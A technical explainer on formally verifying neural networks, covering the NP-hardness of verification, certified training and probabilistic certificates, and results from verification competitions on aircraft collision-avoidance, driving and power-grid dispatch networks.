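The tools nnenum and NNV use star sets, which consist of a centre, some directions, and linear limits on how far a point may move along each direction. Linear limits can describe a set that has been cut by a plane, so a star-set tool can treat a ReLU exactly by cutting the set in two wherever the unit switches. The worked example splits into four triangles, because the lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ are the diagonals of the input square. Over these triangles, y ranges exactly from 0 to 1. If a property fails, NNV can return all the inputs that break it. For the false claim that y is at most 0.5, these inputs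 fill 31% of the square, along the side where x₁ = 1. An engineer can learn more from such a region than from a single counterexample, because it shows whether the failures cover a small or large share of normal operation.

Exact cutting can produce a huge number of pieces, so NNV tries faster methods first. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it runs a fixed number of simulations to look for a counterexample, then computes progressively tighter enclosures, and uses the exact method only if the enclosures are inconclusive. CORA and NNV can also verify closed loops. The tool feeds the set of possible steering commands into a model of the car to compute the set of states the car can be in at the next step, and repeats this for as many steps as required. Any excess in the enclosures carries over into the next step and can grow until the proof fails for a safe controller.

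### Why some proofs take exponentially long

Each unit that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, and a link to a classic logic puzzle called 3-SAT is strong evidence that no method avoids this for every network. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause has three terms, such as "A or B or not C".

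Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, show how to turn any such puzzle into a question about a network with a single hidden layer. Each of the n variables becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The network computes

y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ)

where sⱼ adds up the three terms of clause j, counting x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. Two ReLU units can compute each |xᵢ − ½|, and one more handles each clause. The first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts a penalty of 1 for each clause whose terms are all false and nothing for the others. For "A or B or not C", the penalty is max(0, c − a − b), which is 1 only if C is true and A and B are false. So y reaches n/2 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. The claim "y always stays below n/2" is true if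 the puzzle has no solution and false if it has one, and a verifier that settled every such claim quickly would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A linear program can check a counterexample quickly once the active or inactive state of each unit is known. A method that was always fast at finding counterexamples would prove P = NP, which most researchers believe to be false. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in it. One part of the construction was supposed to accept only inputs near 0 or 1 but also accepted everything in between, so a fractional input could pass for a solution. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof, and its conclusion did not change.

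This result does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about 3-SAT that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted with AI-found algorithms in October 2026. The refutation undercuts a sharper claim in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) that listing all of a network's linear pieces is essentially the best possible method, but it has not made verification faster. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that, for general formulas, the proved running time of Anthropic's algorithm beats existing methods only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results that relied on the hypothesis still hold in slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis that has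 not been refuted.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the networks that Sälzer and Lange construct encode a logic puzzle. Engineers' questions are often easier for two reasons. The first is slack, the distance between the limit to be proved and the network's true maximum. For the same network in the worked example, proving a limit of 2 takes only interval arithmetic, proving 1.5 takes one pass of linear bounds, and proving 1.2 takes either the three cases or Reluplex's backward reasoning.

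The other reason is that many units never switch within the specified inputs. If x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.8, both z₁ and z₂ are always positive, so y is 2x₁ − 1 and no unit needs splitting. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU units is bounded, because this limits the possible patterns of active and inactive units. Small input ranges also limit these patterns in practice, so local robustness with a small ε is much easier to prove than a property of the whole operating range.

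Each of Katz and colleagues' networks has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns. They proved for 42 networks that a certain situation with an intruder directly ahead never produces the advice "clear of conflict", and this took 52,080 splits in total, about 1,240 per network. But on another network of the same size, they ran out of time trying to prove that it never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Nobody can reliably predict from a network's size whether the proof of a new property will finish in time.

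A proof is also easier to compute when the network has few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit corresponds to one line across the input square, and 100 lines divide the square into at most 5,051 regions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns. Froese and colleagues give the general limit as roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) regions for d inputs and ℓ layers of up to n units, which grows quickly with depth. They also prove, under standard assumptions that the October refutation leaves intact, that no algorithm's running time can be a polynomial multiplied by a factor that depends only on d.

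### Training a network to be provable

Verification usually starts after training, and a network trained only for accuracy may have bounds so loose that no tool can finish the proof. Certified training takes the verifier's bounds into account from the start. In interval bound propagation, which a team at DeepMind popularised in 2018, the training algorithm uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's outputs over a small region around each training example, then penalises the worst output those bounds allow. Training adjusts the weights until even this worst-case estimate gives the right answer. This takes little more computation than two ordinary passes through the network, and the same calculation can later serve as the proof.

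The worked example shows how training a network to be easier to verify can make it less accurate. If training multiplied both h₁ and h₂ by 0.6 before adding them, interval arithmetic would give a maximum of exactly 1.2 and prove the claim in one pass, but every nonzero answer would be 40% too low. Real training can adjust many weights and find better compromises, but it is still pushed to keep weights small and to stop differences between inputs from spreading through the layers.

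Later training methods constrain the network less. Some penalise the interval bound only on a smaller box inside the region, and some blend it with the loss on the worst input that a quick search can find. They leave the final proof to a stronger verifier that uses branch and bound. The drop in accuracy was still large in results published by 2024. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ordinary networks label more than 95% of test images correctly. When each colour value may change by up to 2/255, the best certified networks labelled about 80% correctly and were provably robust on about 63%. At 8/255, a change hardly visible to people, the figures were about 53% and 35%. A carmaker would not accept such a large drop in a camera network's accuracy in exchange for a proof about slight noise.

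These figures come from image classifiers with thousands of inputs and do not carry over directly to a dispatch network, whose accuracy is measured as an error in megawatts. For such a network, milder methods may not reduce accuracy at all. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used their mixed-integer program to find operating points that a network misclassified, added them to the training data and retrained the network. On a standard nine-node test grid, both accuracy and robustness improved. This procedure corrects the errors that the verifier finds but, unlike certified training, does not tighten the bounds.

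### Certificates that hold with a stated probability

For networks too large for any of these methods, engineers can settle for a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Randomised smoothing applies to classifiers. Instead of using the network's label for an input directly, the system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and at least a share p of all noisy copies would get that label, with p above one half, then the majority label stays the same for every input within a distance

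R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This is true because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Even in the worst arrangement of labels, a shift by a distance s lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which is still above one half if s is less than R.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.58 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image changes each number by about 1% of that range. The formula does not depend on the network's size or structure, so it works for networks that no verifier can handle.

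The share p is estimated from samples, so the guarantee is probabilistic. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ. Running a network 100,000 times for one picture would take 100 seconds at one millisecond per run, which is impractical for a moving car. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, not the original network, so the vehicle would have to use the vote when driving. Noise makes images harder to recognise, so a larger σ gives a larger radius but less accurate labels.

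Conformal prediction can bound numerical outputs too. Kaulen and colleagues note that NNV includes a version for larger networks and inputs, with only probabilistic guarantees. The simplest form needs only samples. An engineer draws 99 inputs at random from the specified range, runs the network on each, and sorts the outputs. The output for the next random input has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest. This requires only that the new input come from the same source as the first 99, so that its output is equally likely to land at any position in the sorted list.

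In the worked example, if x₁ and x₂ are drawn uniformly from the square, y exceeds 0.9 for about 5% of inputs. The conformal bound would therefore usually be near 0.9, even though y can reach 1. This is consistent with the method, which allows 5% of inputs to exceed the bound. The inputs that exceed it lie together along one side of the square, so if the system operated there for an afternoon, nearly every output could be above the bound.

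Guaranteeing a lower failure rate requires more samples. A conformal bound that fails for at most one input in 100 million requires about 100 million samples, and collecting them on real roads would take impractically long, the same problem Butler and Finelli described for testing.

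## What has been proved about neural networks for vehicles

Most proofs about neural networks for vehicles show that a network, taken on its own, keeps its output within some limit for every input in a stated range. Fewer cover a network that steers or brakes a simulated vehicle. Researchers have worked longest on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where proof is also closest to routine.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

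There are 45 ACAS Xu networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers. The five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system issues the advice with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017.

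| | Situation | Required of the network | Networks checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder far away and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 |
| 2 | Intruder far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 45 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | It does not advise "clear of conflict" | 45 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | It does not advise "clear of conflict" | 45 |
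| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | It advises a strong right turn | 1 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | It advises "clear of conflict" | 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | It never advises a strong turn | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left turn | It advises "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, after a weak right turn | It advises a strong left turn | 1 |
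| 10 | Intruder far away | It advises "clear of conflict" | 1 |

The last column gives the number of problems in the annual verification competition, 186 in total. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per problem, so the whole set fits into six hours. In 2025 three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) settled all 186 within that limit, including the ones that Katz and colleagues could not finish. Engineers no longer need a research group to repeat the exercise, because MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* has been a worked example in a commercial toolbox since the R2026a release.

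The three tools proved 139 of the claims and refuted 47, about a quarter. Most of the failures concern the second property. A network violates it by rating "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the intruder is distant and slow, which leads to a needless turn, not a collision. Some other failures may reflect a poorly chosen property. Katz and colleagues left three networks out when they tested the third and fourth properties, but the competition includes all 45. Those three networks handle encounters in which the aircraft keep their vertical separation for another minute or more, so "clear of conflict" can be sensible advice even with an intruder straight ahead.

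The properties also leave out a great deal. The third applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost exactly towards the aircraft at high speed. These conditions cover roughly one part in 40 million of the full input range. They are dangerous enough to be worth a proof, but a network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in most encounters. None of the ten compares a network with the lookup tables it replaces, although the tables are a complete specification. The properties also concern one piece of advice at a time, not what happens after the pilot follows it.

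Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition added two sets of ACAS Xu problems that only the new version of the property language can express. One set has 50 monotonicity problems on 31 networks. The other also has 50 problems and appears to compare pairs of networks with the same structure.

### How the competition works

Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year since 2020. Anyone may propose a set of problems and choose the time limit for each one, up to a total of about six hours per set. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A set enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it; otherwise it goes into an extended track. The best tool on each set gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a set of 12 problems counts as much as a set of 1,000.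 Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that breaks the property, which the organisers check by running the network on it.

Seven tools finished the 2025 competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It decided 2,575 of the track's 2,699 problems (95%), proving 1,493 and refuting 1,082.

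That percentage is weak evidence about vehicles. Two fifths of the problems (1,080) come from a single set that uses networks of about 4,000 weights to classify sentences, such as questions to a medical chatbot. The winner decided all of these. The 124 problems it failed to decide all involve image classification, the kind of task a car's camera network has to do.

The selection of problems also affects the score. For two image sets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed every image for which simple bound propagation already gave a proof. The winner decided 64.5% and 87.5% of what remained, and would have done better on an unfiltered sample. However, the competition also attracts problems that existing tools can at least attempt, which raises scores. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 25 sets. The results are therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a proof will succeed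 on a network chosen by an engineer, though they are good for comparing tools.

α,β-CROWN had won every competition from 2021 to 2025, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, point out, and it won again in July 2026. That year's field had grown to 13 tools and 3,618 problems, 3,373 of them on the regular track, which now included the traffic-sign, YOLO and power-flow sets. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. Second place went to a newcomer, Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It combines most of the methods that the older tools use: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. Writing a competitive verifier used to take a specialist team several years, so the supply of tools is unlikely to hold engineers back for long. Whether a tool produced so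 quickly is sound is a separate matter, since the competition does not yet require tools to output proofs that another program could check.

### The driving problems

Five of the 2025 sets involve networks that see a road, a sign, an obstacle or a taxiway. The table gives the winner's results.

| Set | Network | What may vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Classifier with weights of +1 or −1 | Every pixel, slightly | 0 | 43 | 2 |
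| YOLO | Reduced object detector | Every pixel, slightly | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| Obstacle images | Image generator plus distance estimator | 5 numbers | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Chinese traffic signs | Small sign detector | 2 numbers | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | Image generator plus controller | 4 numbers | 59 | 1 | 0 |

The three traffic-sign networks classify photographs of German road signs into 43 types. Almost all of their weights are restricted to two values, +1 and −1, which reduces the memory and computation they need on a car's computer. The networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million weights and take square images of 64, 48 and 30 pixels a side. They label about 96%, 95% and 82% of the German test images correctly. The two larger networks correctly label about 88% of Belgian signs and between 81% and 84% of Chinese signs.

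For each network, the proposers picked three test images at random and asked whether the label stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This gave 45 problems, with up to eight minutes for each. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43, proved none and left two unresolved. Nine problems allowed a change of only one step, which no person would notice, and at least seven of those had counterexamples. This is strong evidence against these three networks. It is weaker evidence against networks with two-valued weights in general, because robust training might have helped and the proposers do not mention using it.

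The YOLO set is based on the object detector YOLOv2. To make verification feasible, its proposers replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network that takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels. The detector divides each image into 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes per cell, 845 in all, each with a position, a confidence score and a type of object. The property to be proved is that, after any small change to the pixels, at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this in 61 of 72 cases.

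These proofs cover an important error in a detector, the disappearance of an object that the network had found. They do not cover phantom objects, since any number of extra boxes may appear, or objects that the network missed in the first place. The network was trained on deliberately altered images and with a penalty on large weights, which made the proofs easier.

Another tool, NNV, reported 71 proofs on the same set, but some may come from its sampling mode. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) confirm in *NNV3* that this mode gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues do not say which sets NNV used it on. On CIFAR-100, counterexamples contradicted 19 of NNV's 190 reported proofs once the organisers allowed for rounding.

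Each network in the obstacle set consists of two networks joined together. The first, a generator, takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance ahead. The second estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to stay within a range slightly wider than the range of input distances. Images are 32 or 64 pixels a side, and the largest networks have 68 million weights. Even so, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each decided all 21 problems, because only five numbers vary, each within a small range.

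Twelve of the 21 claims were false. The other nine show that the estimator agrees with the generator, but they are not evidence that it would estimate the distance to a real car correctly, because both learned from the same training process and may share its mistakes. If the generator always drew a car at 20 metres slightly too large, the estimator could learn to read that size as 20 metres, and the proof would still succeed.

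Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, proposed a set that contains no images. Its networks estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from 400 to 800 sensor readings, so a wrong answer would delay a repair but would not affect steering. One group of properties requires the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%, and another requires it to stay stable when up to 16 readings change by as much as 40%. Six of the seven tools decided all 62 problems, proving 39 and refuting 23. Collins describes the set as a realistic case for future aircraft electronics, and of all the sets it is the closest to a problem that an aircraft manufacturer actually has.

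### Distance from the networks in cars

The YOLO network takes 8,112 numbers per image (52 × 52 pixels in three colours). A one-megapixel colour camera produces three million, about 370 times as many, and a robotaxi has many cameras. Carmakers seldom publish the size of their networks, but comma.ai publishes openpilot's driving network. It has taken two successive frames from each of two cameras, shrunk to about 790,000 numbers in all, nearly a hundred times the YOLO network's input.

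A large number of weights does not always prevent verification. The competition includes VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs, and α,β-CROWN decided all 18 problems on it, proving 17. But some of those problems let only a single pixel change, and few units switch between active and inactive when so little of the input changes. The same effect appears in the taxiing and obstacle sets, whose generators have many weights but only four or five free inputs.

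The tools fail when a large network is combined with a wide range of inputs. The 2025 problem set with the most inputs, also from Collins Aerospace, has 1.2 million, roughly as many as a camera image. The tools that attempted it refuted all six of its problems, so it produced no proofs.

The input ranges in these problems are usually much narrower than an engineer would call realistic. The MetaRoom set checks whether an indoor robot's network still recognises an object in a 32-by-56-pixel image when the camera moves. The winner proved 94 of the set's 100 claims, but the movements are only roughly 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, far less than a car's camera shakes on any road.

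### Cruise control in a closed loop

Another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, covers networks in a closed loop. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on 12 problems, including adaptive cruise control, in which a network controls a simulated physical system.

A car follows another along a straight road. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 units receives five numbers (the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed) and outputs an acceleration command c. The car's speed v and actual acceleration a then change according to

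v′ = a and a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where the dash means rate of change. The first two terms of the second equation make the car respond with a lag of about half a second, and the last is air drag. At the start the following car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second (about 108 km/h), the lead car at 32 to 32.2, and the gap is between 79 and 100 metres. The lead car then brakes with a command of −2 metres per second squared. The specification requires that for the next five seconds

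gap ≥ 10 m + 1.4 s × v

which at the starting speed is about 52 metres.

The tools use reachability analysis to prove that the two cars keep the required gap for every combination of starting values at once. For each of fifty 0.1-second steps, they compute the set of states the cars can reach and check that every state in the set meets the gap requirement.

The excess in these sets would grow quickly if a tool kept only a separate range for each variable, because it would lose the relationships between variables, such as the fact that the fastest cases have also covered the most ground. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach avoid much of this by writing each state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small error range. CORA uses a curved version of the zonotope for the same purpose.

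All four tools proved the specification. JuliaReach took 0.5 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. The fourth, immrax, took 0.12 seconds but solved a slightly different problem, because it models the network as reacting continuously instead of ten times a second. That difference can change the result. On a pendulum problem in the same competition, the other three tools proved that the network meets its specification, while immrax found that it does not.

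The cruise-control proof shows less than it may seem to, because its specification is easy to meet. In the worst starting case, the gap is 79 metres. If the following car ignores the lead car and holds 30.2 metres per second, it covers 151 metres in five seconds while the braking car covers about 139, so the gap shrinks to about 67 metres. The rule requires 52. A controller that did nothing would therefore meet the rule for the five seconds the proof covers, but it would break the rule after about 6.6 seconds and hit the lead car after about 10. The proof excludes a network that accelerates hard towards a braking car, but it doesn't show that the network ever brakes.

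The rule is also lenient, since it depends only on the following car's speed. After five seconds in this example, the lead car has slowed to about 23 metres per second. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, with the braking values used earlier, would then require a gap of 74 metres, and the car that did nothing would already be too close. A longer horizon or a stricter rule would make the benchmark much more informative. The tools might well be able to verify either one, since the present version takes them only seconds.

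### Where the closed-loop tools fail

The other problems show the limits better. In one, a network balances a pole on a cart and must bring it to rest within eight seconds. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis runs through 500 steps, and its overestimate of the reachable states grows with each. CORA was the only tool to report a proof, and only after its developers had cut each starting range to 40% of its length. Because there are four ranges, the proof covers less than 3% of the original starting states. In another problem, a spacecraft must dock while obeying a curved speed limit. Both tools that report a result for it failed to verify the controller. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but the computed sets grew too large to prove it.

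On a small drone with twelve state variables, CORA finished in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. JuliaReach completed a proof only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower. Sasaki and colleagues note that these networks all have fewer than a thousand units and at most five hidden layers. Since 2025, the four tools have improved mostly in speed, and the list of problems they have proved, refuted and left open has hardly changed.

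Training helps verification here, as it does for single networks. In one problem, a robot must drive around an obstacle, using either a controller trained in the ordinary way or one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first controller safe and 2.3 seconds to prove the second. JuliaReach could prove only the second safe.

VerticalCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend, using nine neural networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. In one verification problem, the intruder is about 130 feet below, and the aircraft is descending towards it at one of four rates. The specification requires more than 100 feet of vertical separation at each of the next ten seconds, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses among those the advice allows. The tools could not handle every choice at once, so they tested two fixed strategies,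 in which the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

| Initial descent | Pilot takes the middle option | Pilot takes the worst option |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 feet per second | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 feet per second | Refuted | Refuted |

No network could do better in the lower half of the table. The strongest pull-up that the problem permits is a third of the acceleration due to gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, is 108.9 feet above it after one second of the strongest pull-up and 99.5 feet after two. If it starts out descending at 28.5 feet per second, it is 93.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds. These starting conditions therefore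 make a violation of the specification unavoidable, whatever the network advises. Only the row for 22.5 feet per second is useful for judging the networks. It shows that their advice is safe if the pilot responds reasonably and unsafe if the pilot responds as badly as the rules allow.

### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers only five seconds does not establish safety after that. Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer removed this time limit in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for programs that interact with continuous motion, and KeYmaera X, the prover used to check Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is built on it.

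The verification has two steps. First, a person proves in this logic that a vehicle will always be safe if its controller only chooses actions from a permitted set, called a control envelope, which depends on the current state. This proof does not involve neural networks. Then a verifier checks that the network's output lies inside the envelope for every state the vehicle could be in. This is an ordinary question about inputs and outputs, so no tool has to follow the vehicle through time.

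A simplified cruise controller shows how this works. Suppose that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, that the following car closes in at w metres per second over a gap of p metres, and that it can always brake at b. Braking at once uses up w²/2b metres, so the car is safe as long as p is at least w²/2b. If the controller acts every T seconds, it may choose an acceleration a only when the condition will still hold at the next decision:

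p − wT − ½aT² ≥ (w + aT)² / 2b

Otherwise it must brake at b or harder. Braking and any permitted acceleration both preserve the condition, so if it holds at one decision, it holds at every later one. With w = 5 metres per second, b = 3 metres per second squared and T = 0.1 seconds, the car may keep its speed if the gap is at least 4.7 metres. Below that, the network must brake. A verifier has to confirm that the network brakes whenever required, for every gap and closing speed.

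This condition contains squares, but the fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer split such a question into many smaller ones with linear approximations, and use exact reasoning where the approximations are inconclusive. For vertical collision avoidance, they proved the networks safe for unlimited time in two scenarios and listed all the unsafe regions in others. The 2026 verification competition added a set of 50 nonlinear cruise-control problems.

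The unbounded result is much stronger, but it is harder for a network to satisfy. Reachability analysis requires good behaviour only in the states the system passes through from a small starting box. An envelope proof requires it in every state the envelope covers, including rare ones near the edge of safety, where ordinary training data are thin. Someone must also find and prove the envelope, which is feasible for following a car along a straight road and much harder at a crowded junction.

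Some researchers train a second network to serve as the envelope. It marks a region of states as safe, and the verifier must show that every state in the region respects the safety limits and that the vehicle can never leave the region. The competition has 12 such problems, on networks of 1,000 to 4,000 weights for systems with up to six state variables. α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted six. In a related set of problems, about whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, it proved 68 of 80 claims. The proposers simplified that problem by replacing the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply only to the imitation. Someone would still have to bound the difference between the network and the equations before relying on the proofs in flight.

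### A camera in the loop

All the controllers described so far receive speeds and distances as numbers. The best-known closed-loop proof for a system with a camera is Katz and Corso's, for the taxiing aircraft. They replaced the camera with a trained image generator. The generator and controller together take four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for variations in the scene. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre, and measured how well the generator captures plausible images of the runway.

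This combined network became the taxiing set in the verification competition. The proposers had approximated it with linear formulas, each valid for a small region of states and each with an error margin. These formulas are far easier to use in a closed-loop calculation than the network, but the result holds for the network only if its output stays within the margins. An ordinary verifier can check this. In 2025, six of the seven tools decided all 60 of these questions, proving 59 margins and refuting one. A closed-loop proof that used the region with the refuted margin would be invalid until someone widened the margin and repeated the calculation.

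The weakest part is probably the use of just two numbers, each between −0.8 and 0.8, to represent everything in the picture that does not depend on the aircraft's position, such as light and weather. A real runway can differ from the training images in more than two ways. If it is wet, or another aircraft is on it, the generator may be unable to produce a matching picture, and then the proof does not apply.

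### Production vehicles

None of these results covers a network that controls a production vehicle. Researchers built the ACAS Xu networks to imitate tables and trained the traffic-sign and YOLO networks for verification. The ARCH-COMP controllers drive simulated systems.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues trained three networks to imitate an adaptive cruise control like those in real cars. They treated the production function as a black box, fed it a million random combinations of speed, relative speed and distance for each of 16 settings, and recorded the resulting accelerations. The networks have between 30 and 90 hidden units. The researchers proved some design requirements for them with a tool meant for engineers who are not specialists in verification. They had no car simulator, so they drew the inputs evenly from wide ranges, such as speeds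 from 0 to 50 metres per second, rather than from real traffic.

The function they copied is conventional control code, which Demarchi and colleagues say is normal for cruise control in production cars. A carmaker can already verify that code with conventional tools, and would gain little by replacing it with a network that needs a new proof after every retraining. Carmakers need networks to interpret camera images, a task for which no conventional function exists to copy or compare with.

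## What has been proved about neural networks for power grids

Engineers can specify a grid's limits exactly, so researchers have been able to prove properties of neural networks on public test grids since 2019. Most of these grids have between nine and 800 buses, which are points where lines, power stations or customers connect.

### Optimal power flow and its limits

Most of the early proofs use a simplified version called DC optimal power flow:

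minimise c · g, subject to

- power balance: Σg = Σd
- line limits: −F ≤ H(g − d) ≤ F
- generator limits: g_min ≤ g ≤ g_max

Here d is the demand at each bus, g the power generated there, and c the price per megawatt. F holds the line ratings, and H is a table of the share of each megawatt fed in at a bus that flows on each line. The full version, AC optimal power flow, also limits voltage, usually to within 5% to 10% of the nominal value. It limits reactive power too, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing work but supports the voltage.

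A trained network takes d and returns g in one pass. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports measured speed-ups of 40 to 60,000 times over a conventional solver. An operator could use that speed to check thousands of wind and solar forecasts before the next dispatch.

Small errors matter because the cheapest dispatch is usually at a limit. In the toy grid, it loads the line to its 150 MW limit whenever demand is above 150 MW, since leaving capacity unused would mean buying more from the expensive station. A network that sets the expensive station's output slightly too low therefore overloads the line. Errors can also add up. The network usually predicts the output of every station but one, and the last, called the slack generator, supplies whatever is missing. If 18 stations are each set 5 MW too low, the slack generator must supply another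 90 MW.

### Labelling operating points as safe

The first grid proofs concerned networks that label operating points as safe or unsafe rather than choose them. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis trained one for a nine-bus grid. Its four inputs were the outputs of two power stations, the output of a wind farm, and one uncertain load. A point counted as safe if it was N−1 secure, meaning that all generators and lines stayed within their limits both with the grid intact and after the loss of any one of six lines. The network had three layers of 50 units and labelled 98.3% of 1,500 test points correctly, but it labelled 11 of the 1,174 unsafe points as safe.

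For a chosen point, the verifier then computed the largest box around it in which the network's label cannot change. This took 5.5 seconds on average on a laptop. It took 0.3 seconds for a second version of the network with 80% of its weights set to zero, but that version labelled 15 unsafe points as safe, compared with 11 for the first.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis also applied the method to grids of 14 and 162 buses. Some of the labels came from the full AC equations, and on the 14-bus grid a point also counted as safe only if small disturbances there die out. The harder physics makes the labels slower to compute but doesn't change the form of the proof, because the verifier analyzes only the ReLU network. Engineers still need a conventional calculation to check whether a box labelled "safe" extends past the true boundary.

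### The worst case over a range of loads

A dispatch network needs a ceiling on how badly its answer can break a limit. To find one, the verifier treats demand as an unknown and searches for the value that makes the violation largest. For the flawed network in the toy grid, the overload on the line at any demand above 149 MW is

d − (0.98d − 146) − 150 = 0.02d − 4

Over the range from 10 to 300 MW this is largest at 300 MW, where it equals 2 MW.

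Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, did the same for whole grids, using the mixed-integer encoding. They let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and trained networks with three layers of 50 units on 80,000 solved cases. They then compared the worst violation among all 100,000 cases they generated with the worst violation the search could find. The table shows five of their seven grids, and each figure is an average over five networks.

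| Buses | Maximum total load (MW) | Generator violation, sampled (MW) | Generator violation, proved (MW) | Line overload, sampled (MW) | Line overload, proved (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 149 | 998 | 16 | 511 |
| 162 | 7,239 | 228 | 1,563 | 180 | 974 |
| 300 | 23,526 | 475 | 3,659 | 693 | 3,449 |

The networks' average error was below 1% of each generator's range, which is excellent by the usual measure. The proved violations were on average 6.7 times as large as those found by sampling, and 33 times as large for line overloads on the 118-bus grid. In about half of the 35 networks, the worst generator violation was at the slack generator.

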